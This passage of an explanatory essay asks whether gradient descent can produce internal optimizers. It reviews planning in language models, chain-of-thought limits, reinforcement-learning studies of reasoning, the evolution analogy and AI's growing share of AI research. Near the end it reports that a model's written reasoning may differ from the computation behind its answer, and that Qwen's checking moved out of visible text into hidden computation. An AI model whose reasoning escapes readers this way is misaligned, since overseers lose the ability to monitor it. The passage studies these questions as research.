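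Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set similar conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a specific later word or idea, and it must shape the text before that word so that the word fits. One of their tests uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an". In the Qwen-3 models that succeeded, features representing "accountant" were already active and caused the model to choose "an".

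This ability grew with size across models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and those with 4 billion to 8 billion had only the beginnings of the mechanism. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. This finding is more modest than the one in *What's the plan?*. The difference may partly be due to what each study requires, since having a rhyme ready is easier than arranging a whole line to reach it.

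*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a related distinction. A point in the network contains a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme there unusually well. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. The first test alone would be weak evidence of planning, because a first line ending in "fright" already narrows down the possible rhymes, so a probe could do well by reading the sound of that line.

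Even a causally active site does not meet the strict definition of search. It shows that the model has selected a word and is generating text that leads to it, which is a plan in the everyday sense. Search would also require the model to compare several endings and select the one that scores best, for example on both rhyme and meaning. A model trained on thousands of poems could instead retrieve "night" because it so often follows "fright".

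The rhymes are evidence that gradient descent can reach planning even when nothing was arranged to produce it, since the model is a general-purpose transformer trained on ordinary text. The Sokoban setup favored planning more, but it also produced longer plans than those behind the rhymes. The graph experiments of Saparov and colleagues would suggest such short planning when the training data rarely requires a long search.

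### When a bundle of rules is a search

All of these results can also be read as showing that training has produced heuristics that only resemble search. This reading seems natural for the Sokoban mechanism, because each connection only passes activity from one square to the next.

But ordinary search algorithms are also built from simple rules. Suppose the exit of a maze is numbered 0, and every open square without a number takes a neighbour's number plus one as soon as a neighbour has one. The numbers spread until every square that can reach the exit shows its distance from it. A walker who always steps to a lower number then takes a shortest route. No square compares routes, but the procedure as a whole is breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm. Finding local rules inside a network is therefore not evidence against search.

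A better test is whether the rules store solutions to familiar situations or work out solutions to new ones. The Sokoban networks do well on this test. They handled extra boxes, and Bush and colleagues give examples of a network changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared mid-level. Taufeeque and colleagues extended their trained network to boards much larger than any in its training. Stored routes would help little there, while a rule for extending a route by one square works on a board of any size.

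Leela fits the deflationary reading better, at least in part. Its look-ahead varies with the position, and general expectations sometimes override it, which is close to the messy mixture that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted. For the language models, retrieval of common rhymes remains a serious alternative explanation. Ending the first line with a rare or invented word would make retrieval harder for them to rely on.

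The published interventions mostly change which plan a network holds. A more direct test of the strict definition would keep the available plans the same and change the network's estimate of one plan's value. For instance, if Leela represented two lines of play and switched to the second when researchers lowered its estimate of the first, that would show that it compares options by a score.

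## Search carried out in generated text

One objection to the idea that language models could contain internal optimizers is that strong optimization needs recursion. A search program feeds each result into the next round, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and changing its weights cannot add more.

The objection holds for a single forward pass. But a language model adds each token it predicts to the text and runs again on the longer text, so it can write down a candidate answer, read it, reject it and try another. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads before it answers.

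### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists describe the limits of a forward pass in terms of circuits built from simple gates, such as the majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve using the same number of layers for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) recount earlier proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in this class if it answers immediately after reading its input.

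TC⁰ includes sorting, long multiplication and PARITY, so a lack of layers doesn't explain why transformers have trouble with PARITY. The problems that seem to lie outside TC⁰ involve long chains of steps that each depend on the last. Suppose a text lists 1,000 swaps among five cups and asks for their final order. A person would follow the cups one swap at a time, and nobody knows how to find the final order for lists of any length with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. Deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets is probably outside TC⁰ too. Most computer scientists believe the conjectures that would put both problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved them.

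The bound applies to inputs that grow without limit, so a network with enough layers can still search within a forward pass on problems up to some size. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs, for example, found routes in a single pass. As searches get longer, they will at some point need more layers than the network has.

### How writing adds steps

When a model writes a token, the token chosen from its last layer's output becomes input to its first layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out a calculation up to 60,000 layers deep. Each token carries little information into the next pass, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Later passes can also use the activations of earlier ones, but only at higher layers than those that produced them, so only the written token returns to the first layer.

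Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much this adds by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. At each step, the machine reads the symbol on one square of a tape, may replace it, and moves one square left or right. The transformer writes one token per step, recording the new symbol and the direction of the move. It adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then finds the symbol there by looking up the last token it wrote when the machine was at that position.

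Attention computes averages instead of sums, so the same square can appear as two different numbers. If the machine is on square 2 after 4 steps, the average move is 2/4, but after 10 steps it is 2/10. To correct for this, the transformer also computes one divided by the number of steps, which gives 1/4 and 1/10. The pairs (2/4, 1/4) and (2/10, 1/10) are both multiples of (2, 1). The transformer then appends the negative of each number to make the mean zero, and layer normalisation rescales both lists to the same values, so the two visits match.

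The number of tokens a transformer may write before it answers determines which problems it can solve:

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What becomes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Probably the cups and the one-way streets |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | Probably the one-way streets |
| About n | Following any machine with a fixed number of states, which covers the cups | Problems that take a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
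| About n² | Deciding whether a route exists through one-way streets | Problems that take much more than n⁴ steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time | Everything else |

For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 and n² is a million. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a result that one type of transformer stays inside TC⁰ even with that many steps.

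Once transformers can generate about n tokens, any substantial increase in that allowance lets them solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that a transformer allowed about n^1.01 tokens can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with about n. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines are inefficient, and on their own they show only that transformers can solve more with about t⁹ tokens than with t. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap by padding the input with filler symbols, which leaves the problem unchanged but makes the same number of tokens a smaller allowance relative to the input's length.

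These theorems answer the objection about recursion, but they don't show that training finds the required weights. The constructions use an idealised form of attention and need numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical.

### A number puzzle solved in text

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. If a player has to use every number once, there are at most 3,888 ways to combine them two at a time. A model could search through some of them in text like this:

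| Line written | Numbers left | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 + 25 = 55 | 55, 3, 4 | Continue |
| 55 − 3 = 52 | 52, 4 | Nothing gives 32, and 55 looks too large, so go back to the start |
| 30 − 25 = 5 | 5, 3, 4 | Continue |
| 5 × 4 = 20 | 20, 3 | Nothing gives 32, so go back to 5, 3 and 4 |
| 5 + 3 = 8 | 8, 4 | Continue |
| 8 × 4 = 32 | 32 | Stop |

For each line, the model only has to do a little arithmetic, compare the result with the target and find where in the text to resume. The text stores what a search program would keep in memory. The model also applies a rule of thumb in the second line, since it abandons 55 without trying every way to continue from it.

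Search in text also seems easier to learn gradually than search within a single forward pass. Suppose that a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and can recognise a right answer. Its success rate rises to 36% with two attempts, 49% with three and 89% with ten, so every added retry helps. Retrying is useless to a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so the two skills partly depend on each other. But checking an answer is useful for other reasons, and people have written plenty of text in which they check their work. A model can therefore learn to check and retry by imitation before any reward depends on combining the two.

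The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained to search graphs still struggled with larger graphs even when they wrote out their steps, but those models had never trained on human text.

### What DeepSeek rewarded

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested what happens when no part of a model's reward depends on how it reasons. They started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for following a format, in which it wrote its reasoning before its answer. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wasn't trained on worked solutions first.

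For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt out of four is right, it gets a value of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A gradient step then makes the tokens of the right attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four are wrong, their rewards are equal, and the correctness reward gives no training signal for that problem.

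What training can reach therefore depends on what the model already does occasionally. If training samples attempts in groups of eight, a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts produces at least one success in about 8% of groups. For a problem that it solves once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success.

During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer and included more checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In a published example from partway through training, the model squares an equation twice, reaches a messy expression, then stops and backtracks to the original equation, as in the puzzle.

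However, the base model already solved about one contest problem in six. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. According to the supplement, this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. The experiment shows that a reward for right answers can make search in text much more common and more effective, but it can't show that the reward created the search.

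### The same training from two starting points

Gandhi and colleagues tested more directly how much the result depends on the starting model. They trained two language models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 250 steps, with four attempts per puzzle. A right answer earned 1 point and the correct format earned 0.1. Both models began with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

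The researchers used another language model to count four behaviours in the responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. Backtracking was also rare in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so size alone didn't produce these behaviours.

They then gave Llama some of these behaviours before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles that used specified behaviours, and Llama trained briefly on 1,000 of them. Other versions of Llama trained on control texts:

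| What Llama trained on first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large improvement, up to Qwen's level or above |
| Solutions with all four behaviours but wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |
| Solutions with no reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the full solutions | About 30–35% |
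| Mathematical web text rich in the four behaviours | About Qwen's level |
| Mathematical web text with few of them | Limited improvement |

The placeholder text rules out the possibility that Llama only needed to write longer responses. The examples with wrong answers make it unlikely that Llama just learned solutions from Claude, although they still showed how to explore a puzzle. The web text was unrelated to Countdown. A Qwen model rewrote it into questions, thoughts and answers, but it also rewrote the control text, so Qwen's style can't easily explain the difference.

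When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two, which were evidently less useful in this game.

Llama's weights could hold a good search procedure, and the reward was high enough to sustain one, but reinforcement learning from the original weights did not reach one within 250 steps. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what appears in successful attempts, and Llama almost never backtracked. The training signal was missing, much as it is in the flat region around the sawtooth network, and nothing in the results suggests that training would have had to pass through worse models first. Once the examples contained backtracking, Llama learned it by gradient descent in a short training run.

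The experiment covers two small models and one game, and Llama might have improved with much longer training. Gandhi and colleagues also found that backtracking and checking were uncommon even in collections of mathematical web pages. A model trained on ordinary text can therefore backtrack and check its work too rarely for reinforcement learning to build on either behavior.

### New ability or a more frequent old one

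Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever takes a language model beyond what it could already do. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 45% because it has become more reliable on the first problem, but its pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50% because it has lost the ability to solve the second.

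Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but their base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the score for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

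Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming results showed the same pattern, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

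The researchers also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. Most were answers the base model was already likely to write, although this check used only two problems. By contrast, a small model trained on long solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This training also used gradient descent, so the small models were capable of learning more than they did from reinforcement learning.

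Later work has mostly supported this view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of a model with 14 billion weights by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would amount to one problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning rarely extends the range of problems a model can solve. But it criticises the evidence as observational, because no study had supplied the content a model lacked and then tested whether reinforcement learning could teach it. Gandhi and colleagues came close to such a test, but they supplied a way of working instead of knowledge.

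By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes studies that conclude reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by combining simpler ones. These studies use controlled tasks, such as Countdown, to separate the basic skills from their combinations. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, can give a model abilities its base model lacks. This would fit the results on graph search, where a mixture of easy and hard cases made a task learnable.

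The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes findings that reinforcement learning mainly affects a few tokens where the model has to choose how to continue. If the base model writes the solution but uses the trained model's choices at those tokens, it recovers most of the gain in accuracy.

Small changes at such points can add up to a large difference. Suppose a solution needs 20 right choices in a row. If the base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it solves the problem in about 1% of attempts. Raising this to 98% per choice increases the success rate to 67%. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model already had this ability and now uses it more often. If the base model makes each choice correctly only half of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. In a test with 1,024 attempts, it would almost certainly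 fail every time and the problem would be counted as unsolvable, even though every part of the solution was familiar to the model.

Successes on that problem would also be rare during reinforcement learning, but the training could improve the individual choices on shorter problems and then combine them on the long one. This is the most plausible way for it to produce a search that the base model would almost never carry out. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let their models overtake the base models.

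### Whether this makes the model an internal optimizer

The Countdown text appears to meet the strict definition of an optimizer more visibly than the Sokoban networks do, because anyone can read the candidates, the target, each comparison and each decision to accept or reject.

When a model searches in generated text, the candidate solutions are in the text, and the weights contain only a learned tendency to propose solutions, check them and backtrack. Whether this makes the model an optimizer depends on what counts as the system. A single forward pass may do no more than produce the next token, but people use the network together with its text, and that combined system carries out the search. Gradient descent shaped the tendency in either case, so it seems wrong to say that training did not produce the search.

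It is harder to tell whether the model's objective is built in, because in Countdown the target comes from the prompt. If the prompt asks for 45 instead of 32, the same model searches for 45. Such a model has less of the built-in objective that worried Hubinger and colleagues, but its weights still determine how it interprets the target and which results are good enough to end the search. A model that learned to stop at any result that passes an automatic check would search competently for the wrong thing, like the maze agent that looks for red objects.

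The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. Yue and colleagues checked some problems by hand, and on two of them the trained model reached the right answer without ever writing a valid argument. It may have guessed, or worked out part of the answer without writing it down. To test whether the model relies on the text, researchers could change one line, for example from 5 + 3 = 8 to 5 + 3 = 9, and see whether the model continues with 8 or with 9.

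Gandhi and colleagues found that part of the search disappeared from Qwen's text during training. At first, Qwen wrote explicit checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one attempt after another without comment and stopped when it reached the target. To stop there, it must still have compared each result with the target, but it now did so inside the forward pass, where someone reading the text couldn't see it.

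## What evolution and human engineers add to a blind process

Two general replies to the doubt that gradient descent can find optimizers don't depend on measuring a loss landscape. One is that evolution produced animals that plan, although it had neither gradients nor foresight. The other is that engineers keep changing the training setup until capable models appear.

### The argument from evolution

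Evolution is a local search, like gradient descent. Organisms copy their genomes with small random changes, and the changes that lead to more descendants spread. This process produced humans, who can compare plans before they act. If a blind process like evolution could produce optimizers, gradient descent might too.

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of that argument. The first is that evolution's success might show that good designs for intelligence aren't very hard to find, whatever method is used. The second is that engineers might run evolution on fast computers.

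Running evolution on computers looks like it would take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons between them at any time. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^37 operations per second. With other models of a neuron, the estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^44, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

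Evolution may therefore have found planners because it searched for so long, not because they are easy to find. Its success shows that one kind of search can find planners, but a training run does far less searching.

### Genomes and lifetimes

Evolution changes the genome's rules for growing a brain rather than setting each connection separately. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. One mutation can change a structure everywhere it occurs in the brain.

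Evolution could find repeated machinery more easily because a genome can describe a circuit once and reuse it, while gradient descent has to set each copy in a standard transformer separately. Gradient descent's disadvantage may be small in practice, because training adjusts all the layers at the same time. Von Oswald's experiments also showed that an attention layer is already close to a step of gradient descent.

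Brains also keep learning after birth. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. In most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture passes on some of what people learn, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

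Pope argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. He says AI training isn't structured like human evolution, because engineers don't create a learner, let it take billions of steps and delete it before the outer process takes its next step. Experiments with two-level training haven't given engineers much reason to start doing this. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learning as on the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

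Pope's account also weakens the argument from evolution to planners. If people learn to plan largely during their lives, evolution only had to find a good learner, which may be easier than finding a planner directly. But lifetime learning is then a better comparison with gradient descent, because it adjusts connections in response to errors and rewards, and it does produce planners, though researchers don't know how closely the brain's method resembles gradient descent. Pope considers lifetime learning more informative about AI than evolution, though he thinks this is a very low bar. Evolution's role here is like the engineers', since it supplied the brain's layout and the signals the brain learns from.

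### Whether evolution was lucky

Anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level intelligence on most planets with life. In the other, human-level intelligence evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, observers would find that evolution had produced them. Using our own existence to judge how readily evolution produces intelligence is like judging a training method after discarding the failed runs.

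Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Our existence then favours neither easy nor hard evolution. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with such observers, so this assumption multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

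Animals outside the human line give evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human observers would exist even if octopuses and crows were stupid, so these animals are evidence that evolution can produce such abilities without extraordinary luck.

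This evidence supports planning better than it supports human-level intelligence, which evolved only once. However, Betty's behaviour can't prove that she compared plans, just as good chess can't prove that a network searches. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that these animals all inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once. Those nervous systems may share some obscure feature that was extremely unlikely to evolve. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins already present in a common ancestor.

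The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth limits how much luck evolution can have needed. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the period in which a planet supports life. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then proportional to t^n. If Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, intelligence evolved after 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so at least this early is 0.8^n. With seven hard steps this is 21%, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With 100 hard steps it is about one in 5 billion.

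If this simple model is roughly right, evolution needed at most a few very unlikely steps, and ordinary selection could do the rest. That resembles the path of more or less steady improvement that Hubinger and colleagues thought local search needs. But evolution changed genomes and selected for number of offspring, so its path doesn't show that a similar one exists through a network's weights.

### What gradients add to blind variation

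Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal's number of offspring contains little information about which of its genes helped. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight, so it can change all of them in the right direction at once.

Gradient descent's advantage over random search grows with the number of weights. In n dimensions, the average overlap between two random directions is about √(2/(πn)), where 1 means they point the same way. With a million weights, this is about 0.0008, so a small random change that lowers the loss lowers it, on average, by about 0.08% as much as a gradient step of the same length. Half of all random changes raise the loss, so a search that tried random changes and kept the good ones would need roughly 2,500 attempts to match one gradient step. With a billion weights, it would need about 80,000.

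The argument from evolution is stronger where small changes already help, because if mutation and selection can follow a gradual path, gradient descent should be able to follow a similar one much faster.

But this thoroughness is a disadvantage when half-finished machinery makes a model slightly worse, because gradient descent then pushes every weight involved in the direction that weakens that machinery. In evolution, a useless or mildly harmful gene can survive by chance for many generations, and a duplicated gene can change while the original keeps working. A single mutation can also have a large effect, whereas a gradient contains no information about better models that lie beyond a region of higher loss. Evolution might therefore cross some barriers that stop gradient descent.

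In real training, weights don't always move in the direction that lowers the current loss fastest, because small batches make the steps noisy and Adam averages gradients over recent steps. Large networks also have room for parts that don't help lower the loss. But unlike evolution, gradient descent can't change the layout of the network, so in AI engineers do that.

### How engineers act as an optimizer

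Engineers choose an architecture, training data, a loss and a step size, look at the resulting model, then change something and try again. They are searching for training setups that produce good models, so they are another optimizer above gradient descent.

Repeating the same training adds little. Picking the best of 1,000 runs supplies only about 10 bits of optimization, and picking the best of a million supplies only about 20. If one run in 1,000 ends in an internal optimizer, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one, but the chance falls to one in a million if only one run in a billion does.

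Engineers can't do even 1,000 runs with the largest models. Pope quotes OpenAI's statement, in its report on GPT-4, that extensive tuning of such a large model wasn't feasible. OpenAI instead predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Designing this way takes much less computation, but engineers can't use small models to select for an ability that appears only in very large ones.

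Redesigning the setup is far more powerful because it changes the chance of success for every later run. Suppose one run in a billion finds an optimizer, and engineers try 50 redesigns, one of which raises the rate to one in ten. Choosing that redesign takes fewer than 6 bits, but it raises the rate by a factor of 100 million, or nearly 27 bits. Ten more runs would then have a 65% chance of finding an optimizer.

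This assumes that such a redesign exists and that engineers can recognise it. They would notice a success rate of one in ten, but not an improvement from one in a billion to one in a million. Engineers therefore face a reachability problem too. They make progress most easily when each improvement in the design measurably improves the model.

### Design changes that made training work

In 2015, Kaiming He and co-authors reported a failure much like the one in the doubt. A plain image network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and using the rest to pass the result along unchanged, but training didn't find weights that did this.

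Deep networks are hard to train partly because the signal has to stay at a usable size through many layers. Suppose each neuron multiplies 100 inputs by random weights and adds up the results. If the weights have a typical size of 0.1, the sum is about as large as one input, because 0.1 × √100 = 1. At 0.05, every layer halves the signal, and after 50 layers it is about 10^15 times smaller. The gradient shrinks in the same way as it travels back through the layers, so halving the starting weights can prevent the early layers from learning.

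Good starting weights can make a large difference to training. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and co-authors trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers simply by choosing a suitable initialization.

Normalisation controls the signal during training as well as at the start. It rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size, so if all the weights in a layer double, the next layer receives the same input as before. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy reported in 2015 that batch normalisation, a widely used form, let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

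He's team solved their problem with skip connections, also called residual connections. A group of layers with a skip connection adds its result f(x) to its input x, instead of replacing the input. The slope through the group is 1 + f′(x) instead of f′(x). If f′(x) is 0.01 in each of 50 groups, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 10^100 without skip connections and grows by a factor of 1.6 with them. If changing the input wouldn't help, a group can also learn to output zero, which leaves the input unchanged.

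Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed how skip connections change the loss landscape. They trained image classifiers with 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections, and plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the landscape around each trained network. They scaled each slice to the size of the network's weights. Without this scaling, a network with large weights would look flat merely because a change of a given size affects it less.

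Skip connections made little difference in a 20-layer network. In a 56-layer network without them, the landscape was chaotic, and in large regions the downhill direction didn't point towards the trained network. The landscape was even worse with 110 layers. Adding skip connections to the 110-layer network made the low region around it almost the same size and shape as in the 20-layer network. SGD couldn't train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even with very small steps. Wider layers also made the landscape smoother.

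Li and colleagues suggest that the starting point explains much of this. An untrained network usually has a loss below 2.5. In the smooth landscapes, the bowl around the solution extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start probably lies inside it. In the chaotic landscapes, the bowl ends at a lower loss, so a random start probably lies outside it, where the gradient contains little useful information. On this account, skip connections put ordinary starting points inside the bowl when they would otherwise be outside it.

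A slice in two directions shows very little of a landscape with millions of dimensions. If the slice is rough, the full landscape is rough too, but the landscape could be rough elsewhere even if the slice is smooth. Li and colleagues therefore measured the curvature in the full landscape. They found little downward curvature where the plots looked smooth. For one design with many skip connections, the downward curvature was less than 1% of the upward curvature over a large region.

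*On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a smaller example of the same effect. After a network with two hidden layers had learned 1,024 images of digits, the researchers added skip connections from its hidden neurons directly to its output. In the plotted slice, this smoothed the landscape around a small region of poor solutions, so gradient descent could descend from there to the bottom.

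Most of these results come from image classifiers, so they show that redesign can remove obstacles to training, but not that it makes networks search. Curricula, which arrange training problems by difficulty, relate more directly to search. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers can provide a smooth progression of increasingly hard tests, which evolution may lack.

For example, a model that makes each choice correctly half of the time almost never solves a puzzle that needs 20 correct choices in a row, but it solves a five-choice puzzle 3% of the time. If training on short puzzles raises its accuracy to 80% per choice, it solves a ten-choice puzzle 11% of the time. Once its accuracy reaches 90%, it solves the 20-choice puzzle 12% of the time. This curriculum can keep the success rate in training at 3% or higher throughout.

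Saparov and colleagues found a related effect in their graph experiments, although they mixed short and long searches evenly instead of ordering them by difficulty.

### What engineers actually select for

Engineering effort doesn't always succeed. Transformers still have trouble with PARITY on long strings, and the usual remedies, such as a scratchpad or a recurrent network, avoid the difficulty instead of making the original network learn the function in one pass. These remedies are good enough for someone who wants a capable system, but their success doesn't show that gradient descent could have found a one-pass solution in the original network.

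Engineers also select for measured performance, which favours internal search only if search is the best available way to raise the score. If a set of heuristics scores as well and runs faster, they will keep the heuristics. They can also write the search by hand, as DeepMind did for AlphaZero, so that learning to search inside the network would improve the score less.

Selecting for performance sometimes leads to internal search. In the Sokoban experiments, the best-scoring network had no built-in planner, and researchers found plans inside it only later, so they did not have to select it for planning. Rewarding correct answers has also made language models search more often in the text they generate, particularly when the models already backtracked or engineers had first primed them with examples of backtracking.

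Some engineers may prefer systems that don't plan, because they are cheaper to run or because planners seem dangerous. For a task such as sorting photographs, they lose little by this. But if planning makes a product much more capable, one company's decision to avoid it may have little effect on the others. Anthropic has made a similar argument about pausing AI development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*: if one laboratory paused alone, only the leader would change. Such preferences could keep optimizers out of particular products, but they would stop developers from building optimizers altogether only if nearly every capable developer shared them.

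### AI's share of the engineering

AI systems now do part of this work themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. At AL3, AI collaborates under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

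Claude also did the measuring. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes how one Claude agent identified about 15,000 research activities from internal messages and documents, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. So much of the work is close to the boundary between collaborating and leading that a slightly more generous rater could raise the 26% considerably.

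OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives newer figures, which the company published in November. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
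|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same update. The report adds OpenAI's warning that the trend may partly reflect changes in the tasks people gave the agents.

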